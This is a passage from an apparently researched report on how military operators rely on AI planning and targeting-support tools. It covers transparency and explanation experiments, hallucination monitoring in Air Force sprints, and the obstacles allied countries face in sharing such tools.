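Later experiments in Australia found a more uneven benefit. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles in each of 200 missions. The software recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. A simple display showed the weights for travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A more detailed display added graphs showing how the software scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it included. If the software left out rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph, so a student who compared the two could catch the mistake.

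| | Simple display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

At these rates, students would choose correctly in about 82 or 83 of every 100 missions with the simple display and 86 or 87 with the fuller one. Nearly all of the gain comes from accepting correct advice more often. With either display, students followed about seven of the 25 incorrect recommendations. In practice missions before the test, they had chosen correctly about 83 percent of the time without advice, so the advice with the simple display made them faster but apparently no more accurate.

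*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments with this kind of task and found the same pattern. Fuller displays made people faster and more likely to accept correct advice, but no better at rejecting incorrect advice. They also increased people's general tendency to agree with the software. The software in the 2016 experiment was wrong more often, which may have given people more reason to check it.

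Giving people a choice of display did not help. In the two newest of the six experiments, participants could choose the fuller display for each mission but did so only 41 percent of the time. In one experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never chose it. Participants chose it more often for missions that looked difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. A "show details" button is therefore a weak safeguard, because an operator has to suspect a problem before pressing it.

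The recommendation itself can discourage checking. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students the vehicle task with and without recommendations. With recommendations, the students chose faster and more accurately but were worse at judging whether the information on the screen was accurate. The extra information improved their choices significantly only when a recommendation came with it, so removing the recommendations would not have been a good solution.

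Showing the context before the recommendation may be a better solution. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava and Lilly (2023) found that people understood the situation better and had better-calibrated trust when they saw information in this order. A battle manager might see the target, the weather and the available aircraft for a few seconds before the ranked list appears. This adds a short delay, which matters little for a refuelling plan but could be too long for missile defence.

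More detail can also make a message less useful. The 2018 review describes an experiment in which software suggested route changes for a convoy. People chose better routes and relied less blindly on the software when the message gave a reason, such as "dense fog ahead". The benefit disappeared when the message added the age of the report, as in "dense fog ahead, 1 hour". The review suggests this was because "1 hour" could also mean the time until the convoy reached the fog. People also reported more trust in the two versions with which they performed worse. In a second experiment, where people could see information about both routes, giving a reason had no clear benefit.

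The participants in the Australian experiments were students with one main task. Battle managers have to work under time pressure and do several tasks at once, and Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues note that fuller displays did not make up for either in earlier research.

### Labels that show confidence

Confidence labels can be used to point out the recommendations that need checking, but in a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students who saw them did no better overall than students who didn't. About half of the students saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent, and the labels were accurate.

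The confidence labels affected when students agreed with the software. They rejected wrong advice 74 percent of the time when the software was "somewhat" confident, but only 64 percent of the time when it was "highly" confident. Relying more on advice that is right nine times in ten is reasonable, but the students seem to have used the label to decide whether to agree, when they could have used it to decide how carefully to check. The paper cites a similar problem in an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on aircraft icing warnings. Pilots who saw the software's current confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

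Confidence labels on a battle management tool might also be less accurate than those in the experiment. For example, a program without weather data can't lower its confidence when there is cloud. A label would be more useful if it named the source of the doubt, such as "no weather report for the target since 09:00", because the operator would then know whom to call and wouldn't have to guess what is wrong from "confidence 60 percent".

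Explaining a tool before people use it may help too. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested software that advised people how to steer a ship to avoid a collision. People followed the advice more often, and steered more safely, after learning that it took account of safety, efficiency and the rules for ships at sea. Showing confidence estimates beside the advice brought no benefit. The first result comes from a comparison with an earlier study whose software did not take account of the rules, so better advice may explain some of the improvement.

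### Do explanations improve decisions?

Explanations sometimes improve people's decisions, but they can also just make people agree with the machine more often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, a language model, which were right about 70 percent of the time. Some people also saw the model's written explanations, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations led people to follow the predictions more often, whether right or wrong, but did not meaningfully change people's accuracy.

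In a choice between two options, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the software is right. Let *p* be that share. If an explanation raises acceptance of correct advice by *a* percentage points and of incorrect advice by *b* points, accuracy changes by:

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose a persuasive explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept the software's advice, whether it is right or wrong, so it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. If the software is right 97 percent of the time, their accuracy rises by 9.4 points. If it is right 40 percent of the time, perhaps because of cloud, their accuracy falls by 2 points. An air force that tested only average results would conclude that the explanations worked, although they reduced accuracy on the days when checking was most important.

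*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on science and mathematics problems that participants probably could not solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted |
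|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Only the arguments for and against clearly did what a good explanation should do, which is to make people accept more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones. The difference of five or six points is small and could easily be chance, because each group had only 25 people, who judged four incorrect answers each. The paper also concludes that one-sided explanations and reasoning texts increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in its results, this share was highest, at 47 percent, among people who saw no explanation. The stronger finding is that one-sided explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect.

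Explanations helped much more in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people got 72.5 percent of the answers right with a language model's explanations and 48.5 percent with its predictions alone. With explanations, they agreed with more of its correct answers (89.2 percent, up from 62.5) and corrected more of its mistakes (47.5 percent, up from 27.5). These figures imply that the model was right about 60 percent of the time, so people with explanations beat the model, though they still missed more than half of its mistakes.

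The difference is probably due to whether people could check the explanations. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, whereas a person can't tell from a table whether a student's study time outweighs poor health. A battle manager can easily check "the runway is 1,800 metres long and the aircraft needs 1,500" if the display links to both numbers, but "favourable threat environment" gives them nothing to check.

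Other research supports making output easier to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments in which sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers, and others in which questions that prompted people to think helped them spot flawed claims. Features that made people stop and think also reduced over-reliance, although people liked them less. An air force that chooses displays based on operators' preferences could therefore reject some of the most useful ones.

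### When a language model writes the reason

Unlike a program for ranking aircraft, a language model can invent facts, misread unfamiliar terms and write a convincing reason for a wrong answer. Language models are already part of American military planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's language model for military users, and Thunderforge, a planning system tested by US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Both generate courses of action.

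Military abbreviations are an obvious source of mistakes. "AAR" can mean air-to-air refuelling or an after-action review, and "complete AAR by 1400" makes sense with either meaning. Henley reports that Ohlund warned of the risk from models not trained in military jargon and acronyms. A glossary would help, as would a display that spells out each abbreviation as the software interpreted it, so the operator can spot a wrong reading.

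A fluent explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the model wrote calm or forceful explanations for the same predictions, depending on its instructions, so the force of an explanation did not indicate whether the prediction was right. Palod and colleagues point to evidence that even the reasoning text some models produce before answering may not reflect their internal computation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary of that text, which is even further from the computation.

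A matching tool that adds up weighted scores can avoid this problem by displaying the actual weights, scores and data. A language model could still summarize these in a sentence, as long as the operator can see the numbers behind it. If a language model produced the plan itself, the operator has to check the plan against the data, because the model's written reason is just another of its outputs.

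### Would anyone have noticed a hallucination in DASH 3?

Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3, but whether that is true depends on how the word is defined. Henley defines hallucinations as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs". By that definition there must have been some, because even the best tool produced plans that were not viable 3 percent of the time. Ohlund probably meant something narrower, such as an invented aircraft or airfield. The War Zone used the word in its headline about DASH 2, where the example was the infrared weapon under cloud. That error was an omission, which can be fixed by supplying weather data. An invented airfield needs a different fix, such as having the software reject any place that isn't in its database.

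Henley reports that the organisers "diligently monitored the outputs" but doesn't describe how. A thorough check would compare every asset, place and number in a plan with the briefing documents. A person reading quickly would probably notice an aircraft that doesn't exist, but could easily miss a jammer's range given as 120 kilometres instead of 100. Judging whether the plan is viable might not reveal the error either, because the false range may be what makes it look viable.

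If one plan in 50 contained an invented fact and the monitors noticed 30 percent of these, there would be a 55 percent chance that they noticed none in 100 plans. The organisers could measure how good their monitors are by secretly adding invented facts to some plans and counting how many the monitors catch. Without such a test, "we didn't observe any" could mean that there were none or that nobody spotted them.

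There are also good reasons to think hallucinations were rare. The tools worked from a fixed briefing, and Breaking Defense notes that tying a model to data people have checked is a well-established way to reduce hallucinations. The published accounts don't specify which tools used language models. A conventional program that picks aircraft from a list can't choose one that isn't on it, so if most of the tools worked that way, the absence of hallucinations would be unsurprising. It would also be weak evidence of how language models would perform in a real headquarters, where the data change by the hour.

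### One screen for every company's software

Elizabeth Frost told Henley that the common interface in MASH kept the operators' experience consistent and intuitive, but a common interface can also hide which company's tool is running. If the Air Force had three interchangeable tools for each of the three functions, there would be 27 possible combinations, and an operator couldn't tell which one had produced a bad plan. The same number could also mean different things in different tools. One company's 0.8 might be an estimated probability of success and another's a weighted score, and a common screen might show both in the same box. The Air Force could fix these problems by requiring every company to use the same definition and by labelling each plan with the tools that produced it, their versions and the age of their data.

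Zall, who developed the Transformational Model, wants most of the software hidden from operators. He told DefenseScoop that battle managers would work with their normal tools while a set of services ran "behind the glass, mostly transparent to them". He uses "transparent" to mean that operators don't notice the software, which is almost the opposite of what Chen and colleagues mean by it. An air force that buys a "transparent" system could therefore get either kind.

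A battle manager doesn't need to watch programs exchange data, so it makes sense to hide some of a tool's workings. But a tool that corrects for human biases, as Zall hopes tools will, might move satellites up the list because operators usually forget them. An operator who doesn't know this may think a satellite came first because it suits the task best. Since people often don't ask for more detail, the screen should show such adjustments and any missing data by default.

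### Changing Maverick's priorities

Operators at Capstone 2025, a larger experiment run by ShOC-N, had some control over how their software ranked its options. Henley reports in *Capstone 2025* that they noticed discrepancies early on in the Maverick tool's targeting recommendations. They changed the settings that determined what it prioritised, and its recommendations became more accurate as the experiment went on, according to Captain Stephanie Albanese, the experiment's director.

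Chen and colleagues use the term "directability" for operators' ability to change the software's assumptions and guide how it solves a problem. This lets operators use knowledge that the software lacks. For example, an operator might know from an intelligence report that a limit in a plan no longer matters, and tell the software to ignore that limit.

But the conditions made Maverick's mistakes unusually easy to find. The organisers made the environment more complex over the five days but kept the same scenario, targets and air tasking orders, which assign aircraft to missions. Operators could compare Tuesday's recommendation with Monday's for the same target, which they could rarely do in a war. They may also have adjusted Maverick to suit that scenario, so a test with new targets would be needed to show whether the improvement lasted. Henley gives no accuracy figures and doesn't explain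 how the organisers judged accuracy.

Changing priorities can also hide a fault without fixing it. Suppose a tool without weather data keeps recommending cheap infrared missiles under cloud. An operator could lower the importance of cost until radar-guided missiles come first. The list would then look right, but the tool would still lack weather data, and on the next clear day it would recommend expensive missiles when infrared ones would work. Before changing a weight, the operator should find out whether the problem is in the software's priorities or its data. The tool should also record who changed what and why, so that the next shift doesn't unknowingly keep a setting that no longer suits the weather.

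## Which countries study this together, and how?

Canada and Britain have been the most involved in the American experiments. Their battle managers have used the AI tools alongside American crews, and Britain has also run its own planning tool alongside the American ones. Both countries belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Most other joint research on AI in command and control takes place among the same five countries. The collaboration has produced working links between laboratories and some common technical standards, but no published comparison of how operators from different countries use the tools.

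### Allied crews at Nellis

ShOC-N runs two kinds of event. The DASH sprints try out prototypes, while the larger Capstone experiments test software that is closer to use.

| Event | Allies named | Their role |
|---|---|---|
| Capstone 24B, December 2024 | Canada and Britain; some accounts add Australia | Operated the tools; a Canadian led the cell |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Canada | Tested the tools and advised the programmers |
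| DASH 2, July 2025 | None | Unclear |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Canada and Britain | Operated the tools |
| Capstone 2025, November 2025 | Canada and Britain; one account adds Australia and New Zealand | Joined the targeting work and advised; Britain also supplied a tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Four unnamed countries | Watched |
| DASH, July 2026 | None | None reported |

In Capstone 24B, which ran from December 2 to 12, 2024, Major Cody-Jean Carignan of the Royal Canadian Air Force led a cell of American, British and Canadian battle managers. They worked in a Tactical Operations Center-Light, a small, movable C2 centre. Their job was dynamic targeting, which means attacking targets that nobody planned for in advance, such as a moving missile launcher. Henley reports in *ShOC-N Capstone, Human-Machine Teaming experimentation to optimize the kill chain* that the team used the Maven Smart System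 and Maverick, with simulated friendly and enemy forces on a shared map. To include allies, ShOC-N used its 2023 and 2024 experiments to write procedures for coalition members and to get past classification limits on its systems.

In Defense One's *Canada, other allies play a key role in some military AI experiments*, Lieutenant Colonel Carl Rossini, from the Air Force division that develops these deployable centres, described the allies' contribution as "providing crew". That description fits because the software and the simulation were American, although the allies also brought experience of their own regions and priorities. The extra crew was useful. Rossini's superior, Lieutenant Colonel Micah Graber, said that a lot of the work still fell to people, that some operators were "a little overwhelmed", and that larger teams did better. This gives some reason to doubt that AI will soon let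 a headquarters shrink.

Accounts differ on whether Australia took part. Defense One mentions Australian operators, and SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Shadow Operations Center Includes Five Eyes Nations in Automation Experimentation Exercise* lists all five countries as partners. Henley describes roles only for Britons and Canadians, and reports that ShOC-N planned to connect Australia the following year. A few Australians may have come to Nevada without a link to their laboratory at home.

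In DASH 1, Canadian air battle managers worked with the coding teams to develop and test the software, according to ExecutiveGov. It is unclear whether any allies joined DASH 2. A photo caption from the U.S. Department of War mentions only airmen and industry, while Henley writes of coalition partners throughout the 2025 series. In DASH 3, Canadians and Britons joined the military team. Colonel Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that they "were sitting just as the U.S. operators were" and rotated through the same positions. The published 48 percent viability figure for human planners may therefore include plans by allied operators, but the Air Force has not reported those plans separately.

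Allied involvement then seems to have dropped. Henley reports that four allied nations observed MASH, the first test of the joined-up tools. The only newcomers to the crew in Henley's account of the July 2026 sprint are from the US Space Force. DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force next hopes to include every American service. This may only reflect the limited number of seats in each sprint. But allies who watch a demonstration learn much less about a tool than those who must use it to meet a deadline, and they have less chance to get it changed.

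### Why the sprints are unclassified

Foreign operators can join a DASH sprint easily because the organisers keep secret data out of it. Lieutenant Colonel Finney told Henley that DASH's classification level is "intentionally a low barrier for entry" so that allies can take part. The building is off the air base, in downtown Las Vegas, and the Air Force originally designed it as a software factory. Keeping the work unclassified also helps companies, because their programmers don't have to wait for certification on a classified network. The Air Force plans to move successful tools to classified networks later, and in a July 2026 caption Henley describes a government-owned "digital backbone" built to make that transfer straightforward.

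However, the sprints leave out much of what a battle manager would work with in a war. The true range of a jammer is usually secret, for example, so the tool gets an approximate figure. If that figure is 100 kilometres and the jammer really reaches 60, the tool may learn to rank the jammer first in fights where it would be useless. Programmers can correct the figure once the software moves to a classified network, but somebody then has to test the rankings again.

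For a coalition, the bigger omission is secrecy between allies. Everyone in the room in Las Vegas can see all the data. In an operation, a Canadian battle manager might receive a plan that depends on an American satellite whose abilities no Canadian in the room is allowed to know about, and so could not check whether the plan was good. DASH can test whether allied operators understand a recommendation when they can see all the data. To test what happens when they cannot, the organisers could hide a fifth of the assets from some operators and see whether they catch fewer bad plans.

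### The laboratories network

The Capstones also let allies take part from their own countries, over the Combined Federated Battle Laboratories Network (CFBLNet). The network's user guide, CFBLNet (2017), describes an unclassified backbone that carries encrypted traffic for multiple enclaves, which are closed networks with their own members and classification, up to Top Secret. Two groups of countries can therefore run different secret experiments over the same lines at the same time. Each country builds and pays for its own part, and a US defence agency coordinates the whole. A coalition can use the network to rehearse a war, but the rules forbid operational traffic.

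The core members of CFBLNet are the United States, NATO and a communications board of the Five Eyes countries. Others can join as guests if a core member sponsors them. By May 2024 the network had more than 400 recognised sites in 26 countries, according to *CFBLNet welcomes Ukraine as newest guest mission partner* (2024) by NCIA, the NATO agency that runs the European part of the network.

To hold an experiment, the lead country submits a package that sets out the sites, equipment, classification and information-sharing agreement. Security staff from the member countries review it, and every site needs its own accreditation. A simple experiment may get approval in less than 20 working days, while a complicated one can take more than 90. Sponsoring a new guest can take up to a year. Once the members have approved a standing arrangement, later events can reuse it if they stay within its limits,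 which favours partners who meet often. The process suits a Capstone that staff plan a year ahead, but it would work poorly for a two-week sprint with half a dozen new companies.

A country can be a member without all its laboratories being connected. Australia is a core member and hosts one of the network's three control centres, but at the end of 2024 ShOC-N was still arranging links with Australian and New Zealand battle laboratories and hoped to add Japan. The Government of Canada's *The Joint Battle Lab Capability at The Canadian Joint Warfare Centre* (2023) describes a national experimentation network that joins 70 Canadian sites, handles information up to Secret and connects to CFBLNet.

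During Capstone 24B, British and Canadian participants on the network saw the same simulated forces and planning products as the Americans, in real time. Allies can have this detailed view of an American fight without making any decisions in it. Captain Edwardo Ramirez, who led the experiment, wanted the allies to "own a portion of the mission" next time, with their own command and intelligence teams.

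### Capstone 2025 and Britain's Air Power 4.0

Capstone 2025 made some progress towards this. While the Americans used their tools at Nellis, the British ran their own AI planning tool, Air Power 4.0, over the network. Henley reports that the British generated courses of action and gave feedback by sharing air tasking orders. Finney called the direct comparison of British and American AI "unparalleled".

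The Air Force has not published the result of that comparison, and scores alone would not show which software was better. Suppose 80 percent of the plans from British crews using Air Power 4.0 were viable, compared with 70 percent from American crews using American tools. The difference could come from the software or the crews. Having the crews swap tools would help show which. If the American crews rose to 80 percent with Air Power 4.0, the software made the difference, and if they stayed at 70, the crews did. Both groups would need to practice with the new tools first, because unfamiliar software would slow them down.

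A second national tool could also help check the first. If each tool missed 10 percent of the dangerous routes, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss only 1 percent of them. The operator could look more closely wherever the tools disagreed. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because both tools work from the same tasking orders and simulated tracks.

From November 17 to 21, the crews faced the same scenario every day while the organisers made the conditions steadily harder. In DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management*, Finney said they added bad weather and more numerous, more capable threats, cut the supply of aircraft and weapons, and closed air bases. Repeating the scenario makes it easier to see what caused a failure but, as in the sprints, lets practice affect the results. If a crew was as fast on Friday as on Monday,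 the tool might have worked well in the harder conditions, or the crew might have memorised the targets.

Finney described two sets of missions, one for replanning when circumstances changed and one for dynamic targeting. Allies took part only in the dynamic targeting missions. The main figures in Henley's account, more than 300 solutions generated and more than 500 assets tracked, come from the replanning work, so they appear to describe the American part of the experiment. Henley does not say how long each solution took or what share of them were viable.

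The clearest technical gain was enabling Maven to accept J-series messages from the tactical command centres. These messages are the standard format of a tactical data link that many NATO aircraft and ships also use. The Americans were mainly trying to connect their own Army, Marines and Air Force, but a common format should help allies too. Allied officers also served as specialist advisers in work on long-range kill chains, and Finney concluded that future experiments needed more of them.

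Britain and Canada certainly took part. Australia and New Zealand plausibly did too, but the sources disagree and their participation is unconfirmed. The Air Force release names only Britain and Canada, while DefenseScoop also lists Australia and New Zealand and says the event included all the Five Eyes partners. The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) also names only Britain and Canada, but it draws on the Air Force release, so it isn't independent evidence. The release calls the two countries "Five Eye partners", which a reader could easily take to mean all of them. But DefenseScoop spoke to Finney directly, and ShOC-N had planned to connect the Australian and New Zealand laboratories that year.

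### An older experiment with better numbers

The five countries' defence laboratories do research together through The Technical Cooperation Program, which published more detailed results from a 2018 trial than the Air Force has from Nellis. More than 100 scientists at Jervis Bay in Australia tested a control station called AIM, which let one operator direct a group of uncrewed vehicles in the air, at sea and on land. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that 14 organisations from all five countries supplied AIM's 22 software components. One component recommended where to search for threats, and another explained the plans to the operator on request.

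In six live trials, an experienced operator ran the station while seven military experts from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States watched and rated it. The scenarios were a smuggling operation, the protection of a unit and an attack on a base. The experts then ran the station themselves in seven simulated trials, each of which lasted an hour and included 35 tasks. One operator managed 17 vehicles, six of them real.

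On average, the operators completed more than 92 percent of the mission, or all but fewer than three of the 35 tasks if every task counted equally. They responded to intruders in about 100 seconds and answered commanders' questions in about 69 seconds, with over 95 percent accuracy. That response to intruders is fast enough for a smuggler's boat but would have been too slow for the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who had about a minute. The workload was acceptable, partly because the operators dropped some less valuable tasks.

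All seven experts thought AIM could shorten response times, but the trial could not confirm this because it included no runs without AIM. Their trust in the system varied, which Pongracic and colleagues attributed to the system's immaturity, the experts' limited understanding of it, or both. Nationality might also have affected their trust, but the trial could not have shown this with seven experts from four countries, because at least one country had only one expert.

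The trial showed that laboratories in five countries could build parts that worked together in one system. That was eight years before MASH joined tools from competing American companies. The programme later held an AI challenge at the same place. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), more than 150 scientists from the five countries ran live experiments there in five areas of AI.

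### AUKUS, Project Convergence and national research

AUKUS is a security agreement between Australia, Britain and the United States. Its first part covers nuclear-powered submarines, and its second, Pillar II, covers other advanced technology. In a 2025 exercise, the partners put jointly developed algorithms aboard an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft for the first time. The software analysed signals from the three countries' sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. The Australian Department of Defence says the software could find and identify submarines faster than human operators alone, but gives no times or rate of false alarms. The software helps the crew analyse information, but the crew still has to decide what to do about the submarine.

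The partners have also learned to control each other's vehicles. In October 2024, operators in the United States directed autonomous systems near Jervis Bay, and operators at Jervis Bay directed others off the American coast. In March 2026, a shared command hub on Salisbury Plain in England let the three armies exchange mission and sensor data in near real time. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes* (2026) lists common command-and-control software for uncrewed vessels and a shared environment for simulating operations among the aims for the year.

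How battle managers choose between plans has received less attention. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Sydney, argued that Pillar II should urgently address resilient command and control across all domains of war. On May 30, 2026, the three defence ministers chose AI-enabled equipment for undersea vehicles as the first signature project, with deliveries from 2027, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*. This is a sensible choice for three naval powers, but it won't show how a mixed crew uses a ranked list of plans.

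Project Convergence, a series of experiments led by the US Army, deals more directly with finding and attacking targets. In 2024, British researchers and their partners used AI-enabled drones that let one operator find, disable and destroy ground targets. *Building the Digital Targeting Web*, from Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, calls this the first use of autonomy and AI sensing in a real-time military environment. That claim is too broad, since Aegis and Patriot have engaged targets automatically for decades. The more lasting result may be a test that combined an American system for sharing maps and positions with the AI Passport, a British design for plugging AI components into military systems. The UK has a five-year agreement with the United States to share AI technology and hold joint experiments of this kind.

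In its own Machine Speed Command and Control project, Dstl built a prototype in which people and several AI agents share the work of a headquarters. It also helped to define ASGARD, a British Army system for finding and striking distant targets, which the army has tested in a NATO exercise in Estonia. Dstl says the project demonstrated AI's "transformative potential", but it has not published speeds or error rates for either the prototype or ASGARD. Its SAPIENT standard, which sets out how AI-enabled sensors from different makers exchange information, is easier to judge. Any company or ally has been able to build to it since July 2023, and makers of defences against drones have widely adopted it.

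To improve training, Australian scientists watched experienced operators in simulated command centres, then built AI agents that copied how the best teams talked and made decisions. The Australian Department of Defence's *The training force of the future* (2026) reports that participants in an experiment on air battle management training couldn't tell the agents from human role players. The trainees may still have learned less from the agents, since an agent can sound like a pilot but fly unrealistically. But human role players are expensive, and good artificial ones would let laboratories repeat a scenario far more often. They could also imitate another country's radio habits, so that a crew could practise working with coalition partners before meeting them.

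### Does nationality change how operators use the tools?

Nobody has published an answer. The nearest thing to evidence comes from Ramirez, who after Capstone 24B called it "a discovery" that the allied team came together quickly and had no conflicts over operating procedures. That is encouraging for mixed-nationality crews, but it is the impression of the officer in charge, about a small team that had new procedures written for it. Canadian and American battle managers might also be expected to get along because their countries have jointly defended North American airspace since the 1950s, so a Japanese or French crew would be a harder test.

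A shared procedure can also hide differences in judgement. Two crews could follow the same steps with the same list and still disagree about how much danger a rescue crew should accept. In the earlier example of the pilot in the sea, a crew that cares most about speed would send helicopter A, while one that cares most about safety would send B. If American programmers set the weights, a British operator may keep overruling the tool, and a record of those rejections would look like a lack of trust in AI even though the cause was a disagreement about priorities.

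After the July 2026 sprint, Elizabeth Frost told Henley that the mental challenges of battle management are the same in air and space. If so, they are probably much the same in Canada and Britain too, and a tool built for one country should be useful in another. But national doctrine and training may still affect which answers people accept and how readily they question a machine.

Differences between individuals may matter more than either. Operators in DASH 3 ranged from junior enlisted personnel to experienced officers, so if the allied participants were more senior, an apparent effect of nationality could be an effect of experience. In October 2025, Britain's Dstl and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, studied individual differences in trials with British military medics. The trials examined when people will delegate decisions about casualties to an AI, and whether an AI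 can be matched to a person's own way of deciding. The same method would work for battle managers.

A reliable comparison of nationalities would need far more data than a sprint produces. Suppose one country's operators accept 10 percent of the bad plans they see and another's accept 20 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 200 bad plans per country, even if every decision were independent. A tool that is right 97 percent of the time would have to generate more than 6,500 plans per country to produce that many bad ones. Planting errors would be much quicker. Twenty operators from each country could each judge ten faulty plans, mixed in with sound ones, in an afternoon. The nine-country survey by Horowitz and Kahn was easily large enough for such a comparison, but it tested members of the public.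 Finding 20 qualified battle managers in each country is harder, though the laboratories network would let some of them take part without travelling to Las Vegas.

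## What stops allies from sharing AI decision tools?

The main obstacles are secrecy rules and politics. Software can already put many countries' data on one map, but an ally still needs permission to see that data, and its government needs assurance that the American company behind the map will still support it in five years. *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 paper by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also concludes that the primary obstacles are political or bureaucratic. It examines four uses of decision support systems in a coalition: building a shared picture of the fight, choosing targets, deciding what information to release, and translating. Its main example is the Maven Smart System.

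### A common picture of the fight

A common operating picture is a shared map that shows every headquarters in a coalition where friendly, enemy and unidentified forces are. In practice, each country usually builds its own picture from its own sensors and passes parts of it to the others by data link, email or liaison officer.

Much of this work is collecting data. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that many sensors use custom formats that other systems can't easily read, and that analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the Maven project, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. By 2024, the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The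 software labels objects in images and shows all the sources on one map.

Combining sources can also create errors. If two countries' radars place the same aircraft a kilometre apart, the software may count it as two. Labels can differ in reliability too. Suppose 60 percent of the objects that one country's software labels as missile launchers really are launchers, compared with 90 percent for another country's. The labels would look the same on a shared map, even though the first country's are wrong four times as often.

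Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, said in May 2026 that allies who share AI output must ask whose model produced it, what training data and assumptions the model used, and what confidence threshold it applied (Wentling, 2026, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*). A map could show the answers beside each label, but allies would first have to agree on the definitions.

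Allies without a common air picture can fire on each other's aircraft. On March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that all six crew members ejected safely. Defense Opinion's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* blames separate national air pictures for the accident and for wasted interceptors, because two batteries that don't share tracks may fire at the same missile.

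That explanation is plausible, but the commentary states it too confidently. It says air defence operators misread a cluttered radar picture, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. Central Command was still investigating the cause at the time. If a fighter pilot fired, a better map at headquarters would have helped only if its information reached the pilot or the controller talking to the pilot.

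### Choosing targets together

A national caveat is a limit a country places on what its forces may do in a coalition. One ally might let its jets escort bombers but not drop bombs. Another might supply drone images for rescues but not for attacks.

CSET reports that coalition staffs track these caveats in "enormous spreadsheets". A planner who wants to use an ally's aircraft looks up the limit, then often checks with that country's representative at the headquarters, who can refuse. The lookup is slow, and the spreadsheet may be out of date. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, similarly criticizes special operations staffs' use of static spreadsheets, which can't predict how a partner's political caveats will apply in a new crisis.

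Software can apply many of these limits before a planner sees the options. In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the chief of AI in NATO's Maven team, gives the example of an image that a country supplies marked "not for targeting". The team can tag the image's data to keep it out of Maven's targeting screens, which Lubecke says prevents anyone from using it there by mistake.

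Tagging the image is clearly more reliable than depending on a tired officer to remember the rule, but mistakes are still possible. Suppose an analyst looks at the tagged image for a permitted purpose, notices a launcher and types its position into a report. Unless the software or the analyst copies the tag to the new report, the launcher can still appear on the targeting screen. A language model that summarises hundreds of documents could omit the tag much more often.

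Some caveats, like some rules of engagement, are hard to put into software. A caveat such as "only in self-defence" depends on what the enemy seems about to do, and two allies looking at the same track may disagree about that. Somebody also has to replace a caveat's software tag whenever a government changes the caveat.

Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, asks whose threshold for lethal action should apply when two allies with different thresholds share an automated kill chain. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the alliance fields a shared system. This would expose disagreements before a fight but wouldn't settle them. If the strictest threshold always applied, one cautious country could stop an attack by all the others. If the weapon owner's threshold applied, the cautious country's radar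 could guide an attack that its government would forbid.

### From an American sensor to an ally's screen

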